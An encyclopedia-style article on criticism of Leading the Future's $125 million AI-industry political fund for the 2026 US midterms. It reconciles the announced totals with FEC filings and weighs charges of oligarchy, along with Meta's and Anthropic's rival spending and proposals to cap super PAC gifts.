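# Critical reaction to Leading the Future's $125 million fund for the 2026 US midterm elections

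## The $125 million announcement and what the figure counted

Leading the Future is a network of political committees that spends money to help US candidates who favour light regulation of artificial intelligence. Technology investors and executives launched it in August 2025. On January 30, 2026, it announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million to influence that year's midterm elections, the November vote for the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Over the following weeks, journalists, lawmakers, AI-safety advocates and defenders of state AI laws criticised the fund. Some objected that a handful of very rich people would gain too much influence over the rules for their own industry. Others objected to its advertisements, the donors it did not name, or its aim of overriding state law. Critics often quoted the $125 million figure, but less than half of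 that money appears in the federal filings for the period.

### Super PACs, nonprofits and filings

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, so it buys its own advertisements, a form of spending legally termed independent expenditure. It must disclose its donors in regular reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that collects and publishes federal campaign finance records. Each report lists gifts and payments by date and amount, and gives the committee's cash on hand, the money it still holds when the reporting period closes. A treasurer signs the report, and false entries carry legal penalties, whereas a press release has no such check.

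A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a tax-exempt advocacy group that may also run political advertisements. It generally need not name its donors. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, explained that such a group can praise or criticise a candidate by name, and if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it need only tell the tax authorities once a year how much it raised in total. Americans call political spending "dark money" when the original donors stay hidden.

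Leading the Future's network includes both super PACs and a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. The lead super PAC collects the large gifts and passes money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates friendly to data centres only in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online profile of the network and its donors.

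### The founders and the Fairshake model

A Democratic and a Republican operative run the network. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) lists the early backers: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. The network planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and to oppose policies that in its view "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI.

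Leading the Future's main legislative goal is a "national regulatory framework" for AI. In practice, this means preemption, a federal rule that would block states from enforcing their own AI laws. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025.

Leading the Future's design came from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies and investors, spent about $135 million with its affiliates on the 2024 elections. It won almost all the races it entered, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*, published the week Leading the Future launched. Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator and crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Many of its advertisements never mentioned crypto, including one that called a candidate a liar and a bully. A person familiar with Fairshake's approach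 told the New Yorker that it would help friends of crypto, and that "if you are anti we will tear you apart".

Leading the Future adopted Fairshake's split into Democratic and Republican arms and took on some of its people. Vlasto was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. Andreessen Horowitz had been among Fairshake's largest donors, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle, according to Massoglia (2025) in *Money in Politics Roundup*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The Brockmans were new to giving on this scale. Greg Brockman's largest earlier donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to the news site Attack of the Fanboy, which drew on his interview with WIRED.

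Rick Claypool of the campaign finance reform group Public Citizen, quoted in Transformer, argued that crypto's innovation was "openly using that political war chest as a looming threat". This bears on the $125 million because a fund that works by deterrence benefits whenever anyone repeats its total, including its critics. It therefore has a reason to publish the largest figure it can defend, and to do so early.

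### The announcement

The statement came out on a Friday, the same day the network's super PACs filed their year-end reports. It gave a total of $125 million for the second half of 2025 and $70 million in cash on hand. Moffatt and Vlasto wrote that AI leadership would shape economic growth, national security and the country's place in the world economy, and that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery". They added, "Candidates who grasp the stakes can expect us to help elevate that message." By then the network had entered two congressional races, opposing the Democrat Alex Bores in New York and supporting the Republican Chris Gober in Texas, and it said more targets would follow.

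The $125 million total covered "contributions and commitments", so it included money promised as well as money paid. It counted the whole network, including the nonprofit, whose finances are not public. It did not include money that other AI companies, including Meta, had pledged to their own groups.

Press reports that day gave prominence to different figures, depending on which document the reporter started from. NOTUS led with the committee's $125 million and gave the filed figure for the lead super PAC further down. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) started from the filings and reported $50.8 million. The first figure is about two and a half times the second.

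### Adding up the filings

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for August 15 to December 31, 2025, shows receipts of $50,310,579. Of that, $50.1 million was gifts and the rest was bank interest. Four donors supplied all the gifts:

- A16Z Capital Management, a company belonging to Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million on August 22, before the public launch.
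- Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each on September 12.
- Perplexity gave $100,000.

OpenAI itself does not appear among the donors.

The affiliates add only $750,000 to the total. Think Big reported $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, but $5 million of each was a transfer from Leading the Future, and counting those transfers again would inflate the total by $10 million. The outside money was $500,000 from Conway to Think Big and $250,000 from Lonsdale's company to American Mission. The closing balances below come from the FEC's (2026) calendar-year table of super PACs.

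| Committee | Outside gifts | Transfers from Leading the Future | Cash on December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50,100,000 | – | $39,271,172 |
| Think Big | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,381,648 |
| American Mission | $250,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,988,152 |
| Network, transfers left out | $50,850,000 | – | $49,640,972 |

FEC filings from that date confirm $50.85 million of the $125 million, or about 41 percent, but not the other $74.15 million.

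The cash figure has a similar gap. Leading the Future claimed $70 million, but its three super PACs held $49.6 million, about $20.4 million less. The super PACs had barely begun to spend, with independent expenditures of about $362,000 for all of 2025. Their filings are also consistent, since outside gifts and interest, minus every reported payment that left the three committees, match the closing balances to within a few dollars.

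Pledges probably explain most of the difference between the $125 million and the amount in the filings. In October 2025 Massoglia reported that Andreessen and Horowitz had pledged $50 million and the Brockmans another $50 million. By the end of December the filings showed half of each pledge, which would leave $50 million still to come. Pledges cannot explain the gap in cash on hand, though, because they don't count as cash until they are paid. If the $70 million figure was accurate, about $20.4 million was held by organizations that do not report to the FEC, most likely Build American AI.

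The $50.85 million in disclosed gifts, $50 million in outstanding pledges and $20.4 million in cash not reported to the FEC add up to about $121 million. The nonprofit, Build American AI, could already have spent the remaining $4 million or so. This breakdown is a guess. For example, donors may have paid part of their pledges directly to the nonprofit, which would make the outstanding share smaller and the nonprofit's share larger. The $125 million total still looks possible without any fabrication, but the filings do not support the word "raised" if it means the money had already arrived.

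The comparison with Fairshake, the crypto fund, depends heavily on which figure one uses. Fairshake raised $132.8 million during 2025 and ended the year with $191 million in cash, according to the FEC. Leading the Future's announced total nearly matched what Fairshake raised that year, but according to its filings, it had raised well under half as much and held about a quarter as much cash.

### Two errors in the early coverage

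Leading the Future gave $5 million each to two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, and reported a single donation of $500,000 to the nonprofit Build American AI, on October 9, 2025. NOTUS reported the super PAC amounts correctly but put the nonprofit's at $5 million. The totals in the committee's report rule out the larger sum, because the $10.5 million given to the three groups and $539,408 in operating costs add up exactly to the $11,039,408 that the committee paid out.

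The correction makes the nonprofit's funding harder to trace. A $5 million transfer from the super PAC, whose donors are public, would have accounted for a good part of the unexplained cash. Since the super PAC gave only $500,000, Build American AI must have raised nearly all of any larger balance elsewhere.

The other error was NOTUS's statement that Andreessen and Horowitz had each "personally" given $12.5 million. The filing shows that the Andreessen Horowitz money came as one payment of $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, followed by two entries of $12.5 million under the founders' names, labeled "partnership attribution". Those entries list the same $25 million again, because the FEC treats a partnership's gift as coming from both the firm and its partners, and the committee has to show each partner's share. If the founders had also given $12.5 million each from their own money,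 total gifts would have been $75.1 million instead of $50.1 million.

The law therefore attributes $12.5 million to each man, but it would be wrong to say that each wrote a personal cheque. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the two founders and leaves out the firm, while Citation Needed lists the founders as donors and the firm separately as a related company. Adding the firm's gifts to the founders' counts the money twice.

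### Later totals

On February 11, twelve days after the announcement, A16Z Capital Management gave another $25 million, and the committee again attributed half to each founder. This completed the $50 million the two had pledged. The gift did not appear in FEC filings until mid-April, when Leading the Future filed its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March. The report listed $51.1 million in cash, after the committee had sent another $5 million to each of its affiliated super PACs and $3 million to a state committee in Florida.

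At the time of that filing, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Disclosed outside gifts had by then reached $75.85 million, about 54 percent of the claim. The claimed total rose by roughly $15 million between January and April, although Andreessen Horowitz alone had given $25 million. If that gift had been new money, the total should have reached $150 million. The January figure most likely already included it as a commitment, which fits the breakdown above. If so, the roughly $15 million of growth came from gifts or pledges that do not appear in the super PACs' filings.

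The Brockmans' remaining $25 million is harder to trace. Attack of the Fanboy reported that the couple had pledged that sum for 2026, on top of the $25 million they had already given to Leading the Future and $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. As of December 2026, Citation Needed listed only their first $25 million to the network. They may have given the rest to the nonprofit, where no public record would name them, or they may not have given it.

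Citation Needed's combined total for the network, $80.8 million, also needs a small correction because it includes $5.5 million for Think Big, of which only Conway's $500,000 came from outside the network. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that nearly everything else the committee received up to mid-October, $24.5 million, came from Leading the Future. The disclosed outside gifts in Citation Needed's list total $75.85 million, the same as in April.

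A critic writing in 2026 could thus choose among several figures that looked accurate. Coverage of the August 2025 launch used $100 million, a funding goal backed by pledges. In February, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) put the donors' money at $50 million, the most that anyone could then verify, while others repeated the $125 million. On May 5, three weeks after the network had updated its figure to $140 million, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) still used "over $125 million".

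## The charge of oligarchy

Four people supplied nearly all the money that Leading the Future's main super PAC reported for 2025, and critics called this oligarchy. Whether the charge holds depends on what oligarchy means, which most of these critics did not explain. Which total is right matters less, since $50 million from four people raises the same objection as $125 million would.

### Who said it

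The phrase "what oligarchy looks like" comes from Matthew Stoller, a researcher at the anti-monopoly American Economic Liberties Project, who was reacting to news that the super PAC would spend at least $100 million on the midterms. *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, quotes him in its headline and says CNN reported the news "on Wednesday". *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026), a notice from Syracuse University's Maxwell School, dates the CNN story to February 11, so the Common Dreams article appeared that day or shortly after.

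CNN's David Wright, in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* (2026), reported more than $50 million in FEC records and more than $100 million in pledges. Stoller was responding to the larger figure. CNN later corrected the story to clarify that some current executives of Palantir, a data company that works for the military and for immigration authorities, had donated to political committees but not to Leading the Future. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale does back the network. The company's chief executive, Alex Karp, and another co-founder, Peter Thiel, gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2025 to committees aligned with Republican leaders in Congress. The distinction between Palantir's current executives and Leading the Future's donors mattered in Democratic primaries, where several candidates were already giving away donations from Palantir employees.

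Some later pages misidentified both the donors and the source of Stoller's phrase. *Silicon Valley's Civil War* (2026), an apparently machine-written article dated February 14, lists Palantir itself as a main backer. It also attributes the phrase to Senator Bernie Sanders, in an unspecified press release, and a matching quotation to Senator Elizabeth Warren, but links to no source for either. The Sanders attribution is believable because he often uses the word "oligarchs", but without a primary source the phrase should still be attributed to Stoller.

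### What Sanders and Warren said

Sanders had attacked this kind of spending before the $125 million announcement. On December 19, 2025, he posted that "Big Tech Oligarchs" would spend hundreds of millions to defeat candidates who worried about AI, according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Warns Billionaires Are Buying Elections* (2025). He attached a Washington Post report that described Leading the Future.

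Sanders made his clearest remark on election money in February 2026 to HuffPost, saying that billionaires would "do everything to elect people to give them a green light". Hackwhackers' blog post *Tech Industry Trying to Buy 2026 Elections* (February 14, 2026) reproduces the comments. The HuffPost article quoted Sanders just after describing Leading the Future's plans, but he did not name the fund in the quoted words.

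For the rest of February, Sanders talked mostly about who would profit from AI. At Stanford University on February 20, he asked whether "a handful of billionaires" or the general public would benefit, Gambino reported in the Guardian article *'Slow this thing down'*. Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, appeared with him and warned of "oligarchic capture" of the wealth AI creates. Finviz quoted a clip Sanders posted that day, in which he said "these same oligarchs" were pushing AI and robotics.

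Sanders's Senate speech of February 25, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026), took the same line but did not attack the fund. He argued that the richest people in the country were investing in AI to increase their wealth and power, and he called for a ban on new data centres. He did not mention super PACs, campaign donations or the midterms. He named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Thiel as the men driving the technology, but none of them appears among Leading the Future's disclosed donors.

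Warren's record is thinner. On January 12, more than two weeks before the announcement, she urged Democrats to resist the influence of rich technology donors. *Democrats should reject tech influence to win elections, Warren says* (Feiner, 2026) reported that she singled out Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a Democratic donor. Two statements she issued while the fund was in the news were about other subjects. The Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026) concerned AI chip exports. The next day, her Senate office's *Warren Statement on Trump DOJ Ousting Top Antitrust Official* (2026) accused lobbyists of trying to sell merger approvals.

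### What the word means

The legal scholar Julie Cohen, in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), defines oligarchy as "extreme concentrations of material wealth deployed to obtain and protect durable personal advantage". She builds on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who distinguishes oligarchs from elites and capitalists, two groups often confused with them. Elites hold power in every society, whether or not they are rich, while oligarchs can exist only where some people are vastly richer than others. Oligarchs also differ from capitalists, whose business activity has political effects, in that they spend their money on politics itself and affect the economy as a result.

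Oligarchy in this sense can exist inside a democracy. Winters calls that version a civil oligarchy, in which the rich give up private force and rely on courts and laws to protect their property. In his account, they put most of their political effort into avoiding taxes. Cohen thinks this account omits "wealth offense", her term for very rich people's pursuit of rules that multiply their wealth, for which they need an active state. In her view, technology oligarchs praise deregulation but do not want power spread more widely.

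Leading the Future's main goal, preemption, fits that description fairly well because it relies on federal power. President Trump has already helped the industry by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but, as Common Dreams pointed out, a later president could cancel that order. An act of Congress would be much harder to undo, which gives donors who want a lasting advantage a reason to spend on congressional races.

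### Testing the argument

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published in September, makes the fullest case. It argues roughly that a very small group provides the money and, since it profits from AI, has a direct stake in how the government regulates it. The paper contends that because this group can give far more than almost any other American, its preferences drown out everyone else's, and the result is what the organisation calls a "plutocracy", or rule by the rich.

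The claim about the small group has the strongest support. Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of the $50.3 million that the lead super PAC reported for 2025, or more than 99 percent. The four represent only two decision-makers, a married couple and one venture capital firm. By April, the same four people still accounted for all but $850,000 of the network's disclosed outside gifts. The nonprofit's donors could be more varied, but if the announced $125 million counted the four donors' pledges in full, as seems likely, they were responsible for at least 80 percent of it.

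No one seriously disputes that the donors have a financial stake. Greg Brockman is president of OpenAI, which Campaign Legal Center values at close to $1 trillion, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. How directly a law affects them varies. New York's RAISE Act, for example, applies to large AI developers, so it would bind OpenAI but probably few of the startups in a venture capital portfolio. A financial interest doesn't show that the donors are insincere. Lonsdale told CNBC in November 2025 that "we are on the verge of something amazing for our civilization" and that populists and a patchwork of state rules could break it. He may well believe this and also expect to profit from it.

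A person may give a candidate at most about $7,000 directly. Each of the four donors gave the super PAC $12.5 million in 2025, as much as nearly 1,800 people giving that maximum. Matching all four would take two million people giving $25 each. Yet the gifts were small relative to the donors' wealth. If Andreessen is worth about $2 billion, the figure Scott Alexander uses on his blog Astral Codex Ten, then even $25 million, his share of the firm's two gifts, is 1.25 percent of his fortune.

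The conclusion is the weak point, because Cohen's definition requires the donors to have used their wealth to obtain an advantage. They had the means and a motive to buy one, but a donation can fail. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported days before the election that AI super PACs were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. They also do not seem to have drowned out the public on AI itself, since Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area.

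Money can change what politicians do without changing what voters think. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, blamed money for many Democrats' silence on AI. He said in The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* that the industry had "made it known to everybody, they're coming after you". Shakir is not neutral, and such silence is difficult to measure. But if he is right, the fund could have gained influence even in races it never entered.

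### Politics as an investment

Alex Bores, the New York Democrat whom Leading the Future opposed, explained the size of the fund as a business decision. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* (January 2026), he called $100 million "an insane amount for anyone to be spending" but compared it to a venture capital investment, "because their returns could be trillions".

Like any risky bet, a gift is worth making if the chance that it changes policy, multiplied by what the change is worth to the donor, exceeds the amount given. If a friendlier Congress were worth $1 trillion to the AI industry, and the donors received all of it, a $100 million fund would need only one chance in 10,000 of bringing it about. But the donors would receive only part of the gain. If their share were 1 percent, the fund would need one chance in 100. Those are still good odds for a venture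 capitalist, but because companies that give nothing would share the gain, most might prefer to let somebody else pay.

Alexander had considered the same puzzle in an October 2025 post, *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*. Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections and $12 billion on almonds that year. If politics pays so well, he asked, why do rich industries spend so little on it? He found no good answer, but he thought the crypto industry had shown what happens when an industry spends heavily. By his figures, its super PAC Fairshake raised $260 million for 2024, against $87 million for the pro-Israel group AIPAC and $20 million for the next-largest industry group, in real estate. Friendly policy and higher crypto prices followed.

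When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Public Citizen co-president Lisa Gilbert also argued, in a statement titled *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*, that big spending "pays off in lax regulation". Cooper (2026), in the American Prospect, went further, saying that the crypto industry had bought the government and received "a big package of deregulation" in return.

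Crypto's success is the best evidence for the investment argument, but it is only one case. Alexander conceded that nobody can prove Katie Porter would have won her Senate primary without Fairshake's advertisements. Crypto companies also gave heavily to Trump, so it is hard to tell which spending produced which results. The AI industry's gains are similarly hard to credit to the fund. NOTUS noted that the industry's big wins in 2025 came from the president, who moved against state AI laws and allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. The industry had lost twice in Congress, which the fund was trying to change.

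When Bores spoke of trillions, he was imagining donors with "unbridled control" over work, schools, utility bills and the climate. But his own law requires safety protocols and incident reports from large developers, and it seems unlikely that blocking such rules would be worth trillions to anyone. His argument is stronger if the donors fear much heavier regulation later and want to stop it early.

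### The industry's replies

When reporters asked about the money, Leading the Future spokesman Jesse Hunt mostly defended the policy. He told NOTUS that the group would support leaders who wanted a "clear, consistent national framework" and that its opponents would open the door to China. In comments to CNN, he warned against policymakers who "fall prey to fringe ideology". Even if a national rule is a good idea, defending it does not answer an objection about who gets to choose it.

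A more direct reply is that the spending is legal. The Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations and outside groups to spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, and a federal appeals court then lifted the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently. Another reply is that much of the money has been publicly disclosed, which is how critics can name the four donors. Neither point really answers the charge of oligarchy, since Winters's civil oligarchs work through the law by definition.

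The network also supports both parties, as Fortune reported when the network launched. This is evidence against the view that it is a Republican front, but it does little to reassure people who think the donors want influence whichever party wins.

A harder objection for the critics is that rich donors also fund the other side. On February 12, Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First, the rival network, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). By April, Public First's nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash, and Axios found that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen started a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million for Bores, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million in AI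 industry gifts includes Anthropic's money, so it combines donors on opposing sides.

Alexander had expected something like this. He wrote that US political spending is so small that one or two determined billionaires can distort it, but also that others can afford to oppose them. He suggested that a thousand committed people giving $7,000 each would have real influence. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson was more confident, telling NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public opinion than $100 million and 15 percent.

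Opposition of this kind weakens the claim that one group dominates the debate, but the term "oligarchy" could still apply, because Winters's theory allows for oligarchs who fight each other. A contest between rich donors can also leave out positions that none of them wants to fund. Axios' *AI's populist moment* (2026) reported on February 20 that no AI super PAC, including those with Anthropic's backing, had sided with the candidates who shared Sanders's views on AI. Voters who wanted to stop new data centres had no well-funded ally, unlike those who wanted safety rules.

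### "Corporate supremacist" super PACs

Public Citizen offered a different label at the end of June. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, Rick Claypool (2026) used "corporate supremacist" for super PACs that put their business backers' interests ahead of any party or candidate. These groups enter both parties' primaries and will support or attack nominees of either party in November. He applied the term to Leading the Future, Fairshake and Win for America, a super PAC financed by online betting companies. By his count, corporations had already spent $517 million on the 2026 federal elections, more than in the entire 2024 cycle, with 57 percent coming from crypto, technology and betting companies.

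The label explains why the super PAC's support for both parties did not reassure critics. It also shifts the blame from rich individuals to companies, but Leading the Future's funding doesn't fit neatly into either category. Claypool counted $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, about two-thirds of the super PAC's $75.1 million in contributions, as corporate money, though it also counts as the firm's two founders' own. Almost all the rest came from the Brockmans, who gave as individuals.

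Part of the definition would also fit Public First, which works in both parties, puts AI policy first and has a large AI company behind it. Claypool mentions Anthropic's $20 million only as an example of money missing from FEC records. Excluding Public First from the label would require arguing that stricter rules do not serve Anthropic's business, a claim the company's critics dispute.

### The Abolish Super PACs Act

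Claypool endorsed the Abolish Super PACs Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had introduced on May 20. The bill would limit an individual's contributions to a super PAC to $5,000. *Sanders, Lee to Introduce Bill to Abolish Super PACs* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, names AI super PACs among the bill's targets and lists 17 other House members as cosponsors. In it, Sanders did connect oligarchy to election money: "They, as oligarchs, get to buy the candidates."

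Under that cap, the four donors who gave $12.5 million each in 2025 could have given only $5,000 each, for a total of $20,000 instead of $50 million. Sending the money through Andreessen Horowitz should not have let them give more, because of the FEC's rule on partnerships. Leading the Future would have needed 10,000 people giving the maximum to raise $50 million.

Federal law already limits contributions to ordinary PACs, which may give money to candidates, to $5,000. Comparing the two AI camps, a reader commenting on Transformer wrote that the Brockmans' $50 million pledge was 10,000 times what any Anthropic employee could give to AnthroPAC, the company's ordinary PAC. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because its employees may also give unlimited amounts to super PACs.

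The cap on individual gifts to super PACs would probably shift some of the money to other channels. A billionaire could still buy advertisements directly or give to a nonprofit such as Build American AI, where the public would learn less about the donor than it does now. The cap also would not have stopped Anthropic's $20 million gift, because a company gave it to a nonprofit.

The bill would also have to survive in court. Sanders and Lee argue in *Abolish Super PACs Act*, their summary of the bill, that Congress never meant to create super PACs and may close a "judicially created loophole". They target the appeals court's ruling on contributions and would leave *Citizens United* in place, although Sanders wants to overturn that too. The Supreme Court seemed unlikely to be sympathetic. On June 30, it decided another campaign finance case 6–3. According to Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'*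 (2026), reform advocates warned that the ruling would give rich donors one more way to win favour with politicians.

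## How press reports reached totals of hundreds of millions

Early criticism focused on Leading the Future, but by the end of February reporters were describing an election campaign by the AI industry as a whole. Leading the Future, Meta and Anthropic had by then announced a combined total of about $210 million, so the phrase "hundreds of millions" was just about accurate. Without Anthropic, whose money supports regulation, the total was $190 million. According to public records at the time, donors had paid at most about $116 million of that.

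### From one fund to an industry

The phrase "hundreds of millions" was in use before anyone had counted the AI money separately. On February 2, Moore (2026) wrote on the news site Sludge that super PACs backed by crypto, AI and the pro-Israel lobby had stockpiled "hundreds of millions in cash". The crypto fund Fairshake held $191 million, AIPAC's super PAC held $96 million and Leading the Future held about $50 million. The AI money was only about 15 percent of the combined $337 million.

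A mid-February HuffPost article, which Hackwhackers quoted at length, dealt mainly with Leading the Future but presented it as the work of "AI companies" copying crypto. It put the fund's plans at $100 million or more and called it "backed by OpenAI", although the donor is OpenAI's president, not the company. HuffPost also listed $5 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, under congressional races, but he was running for governor of Florida. Part of that $5 million may only have been pledged, since the fund's filing for January to March shows $3 million going to a state committee in Florida.

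Some press reports also presented fundraising totals as planned spending. On February 12, Bloomberg Government reported that Leading the Future "plans to spend $125 million this year". That figure was the network's fundraising total for 2025 and included commitments, so the network could spend that much in 2026 only if its donors kept their promises or new donors contributed.

By February 26, the trade publication Capacity was describing "Silicon Valley's biggest AI giants" as ready to bankroll the midterms (*Tech titans' political war chest*, 2026). Meta was the main addition since the start of the month.

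### Meta's $65 million

On February 18, the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on the 2026 elections (summarised in Common Dreams, 2026). Meta had two new super PACs, Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats in Illinois and Forge the Future Project for Republicans in Texas. The company had previously been cautious about campaigns, making small donations through its corporate PAC and contributing to presidential inaugurations.

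Politico had reported the figure more than two weeks earlier, on February 2, in a story carried by AllSides as *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). That story named two other groups, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), both launched in autumn 2025.

The two stories attributed the same $65 million to different pairs of groups, so a reader who added them would get $130 million. The $65 million is almost certainly a single budget. In August, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), citing the New York Times, still gave $65 million as the total for Meta's super PACs and listed California, Illinois and Texas together.

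Common Dreams also wrongly said that the new super PACs would work on congressional races. AllSides and the Arizona Capitol Times both report that Meta was backing candidates for state office. Meta had presented its groups as a response to a flood of burdensome state AI bills. Leading the Future wants Congress to override such laws, whereas Meta was trying to elect state politicians who would not pass them. Both efforts aim to limit state regulation of AI, but Meta's $65 million could not directly help elect a Congress that would override state laws. The money could still have a large effect, because most state legislative campaigns cost far less than congressional ones.

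Reed Showalter, a Democrat running for the US House in Illinois's 7th district, responded to the report on social media: "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech." He wanted representatives who would take an honest look at AI and regulate it accordingly. Alex Bores told CNN the same day that the companies were "terrified" of officials who would hold them accountable. The watchdog account @OilPACTracker predicted that the money would become a liability for Meta if voters learned about it.

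Common Dreams quoted only these three, two of whom were candidates who could gain from opposing technology companies. Showalter was running for federal office, so he was not describing a threat to his own campaign. But his objection to politicians "bought by Big Tech" applies equally to state legislators, and it doesn't depend on the error about which races Meta had entered.

### Rebuilding the total

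The table below adds up the largest announcements through the end of March. The "paid" column uses what was public at the time. It assumes Meta and Anthropic had paid, because Politico described Meta's money as already in its super PACs and Anthropic announced its gift as a donation.

| Source of money | Announced | Paid, at most | Races | Position on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | $50.85 million | Mainly federal | One light national rule, overriding state laws |
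| Meta's groups | $65 million | $65 million | State | Against stricter state AI laws |
| Anthropic, to Public First | $20 million | $20 million | Federal policy | For stronger rules |
| **Total, end of February** | **$210 million** | **$135.85 million** | | |
| **The same without Anthropic** | **$190 million** | **$115.85 million** | | |
| Innovation Council Action (March 29) | $100 million | None disclosed | Mainly federal | For blocking state laws |
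| **Total, end of March** | **$310 million** | **$135.85 million** | | |
| **The same without Anthropic** | **$290 million** | **$115.85 million** | | |

Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million, which was not yet public, would raise each total in the "paid" column by that amount. Even with it, the industry's side had paid in at most about $141 million.

Leaving Anthropic out makes sense if the total is meant to measure pressure for lighter regulation. Another reason to exclude its $20 million from a count of election money is that, as Sledge reported, Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. However, the gift may still have freed other funds for campaigning.

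The industry's side reached $200 million by the end of March only with Innovation Council Action included. The New York Times reported in *New Political Group to Push Trump's A.I. Agenda in Midterms* (2026) that the group planned to spend $100 million or more that year. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, led the group, and it had the blessing of David Sacks, a White House AI adviser. Unlike Leading the Future, it was openly aligned with Trump and planned to help supporters of his AI agenda and attack its opponents.

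The $100 million was for all the group's activities, including a campaign for White House guidelines meant to block state AI laws. The group was a nonprofit that expected to start a super PAC, so its announcement did not show how much would go to elections, and no FEC filing could confirm that it had the money. Other groups have fallen far short of similar promises. In *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, published in The Nation, Moore (2026) noted that the crypto group Fellowship PAC had advertised $100 million in pledges in September 2025. It held about $8 million at the end of March.

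### Against Fairshake and MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. started 2026 with more than $304 million in cash after raising over $289 million in 2025, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* (2026). Fairshake had $191 million in cash. February's AI announcements totaled $210 million, more than Fairshake's reserve, but that money was promised rather than on hand.

Leading the Future's super PACs held $49.6 million, 16 percent of the cash held by MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC. If all $65 million from Meta was already in its groups' accounts, the combined total would be about $115 million. That is 60 percent of the reserve held by Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and 38 percent of MAGA Inc.'s. The AI industry therefore entered the year as a large political spender, but a smaller one than crypto and far smaller than MAGA Inc.

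The three pools of money also share donors. Andreessen Horowitz funds both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and its founders and Greg Brockman have given to MAGA Inc. Semafor, citing the New York Times, called the firm the largest donor in the midterms up to that point. Counting everything AI investors gave to politics would therefore produce a much larger total than counting only money given to influence AI policy, but it would include gifts made for crypto or for Trump. Most press reports did not make clear which total they were using.

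Reporters also disagreed on the size of Fairshake's 2024 crypto campaign, the usual benchmark. Moore reported more than $133 million in independent expenditures, while CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) put Fairshake's spending at $200 million. Leading the Future's announced $125 million is nearly equal to the lower figure but less than two-thirds of CNBC's.

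### Later counts

In May, Moore counted more than $321 million raised by 14 federal and state super PACs funded by AI and crypto companies. This total is more reliable than most because it came from filings and left out Innovation Council Action's pledge, but it again combined two industries. The headline also described the money as amassed "in 2026", although the election cycle began in January 2025.

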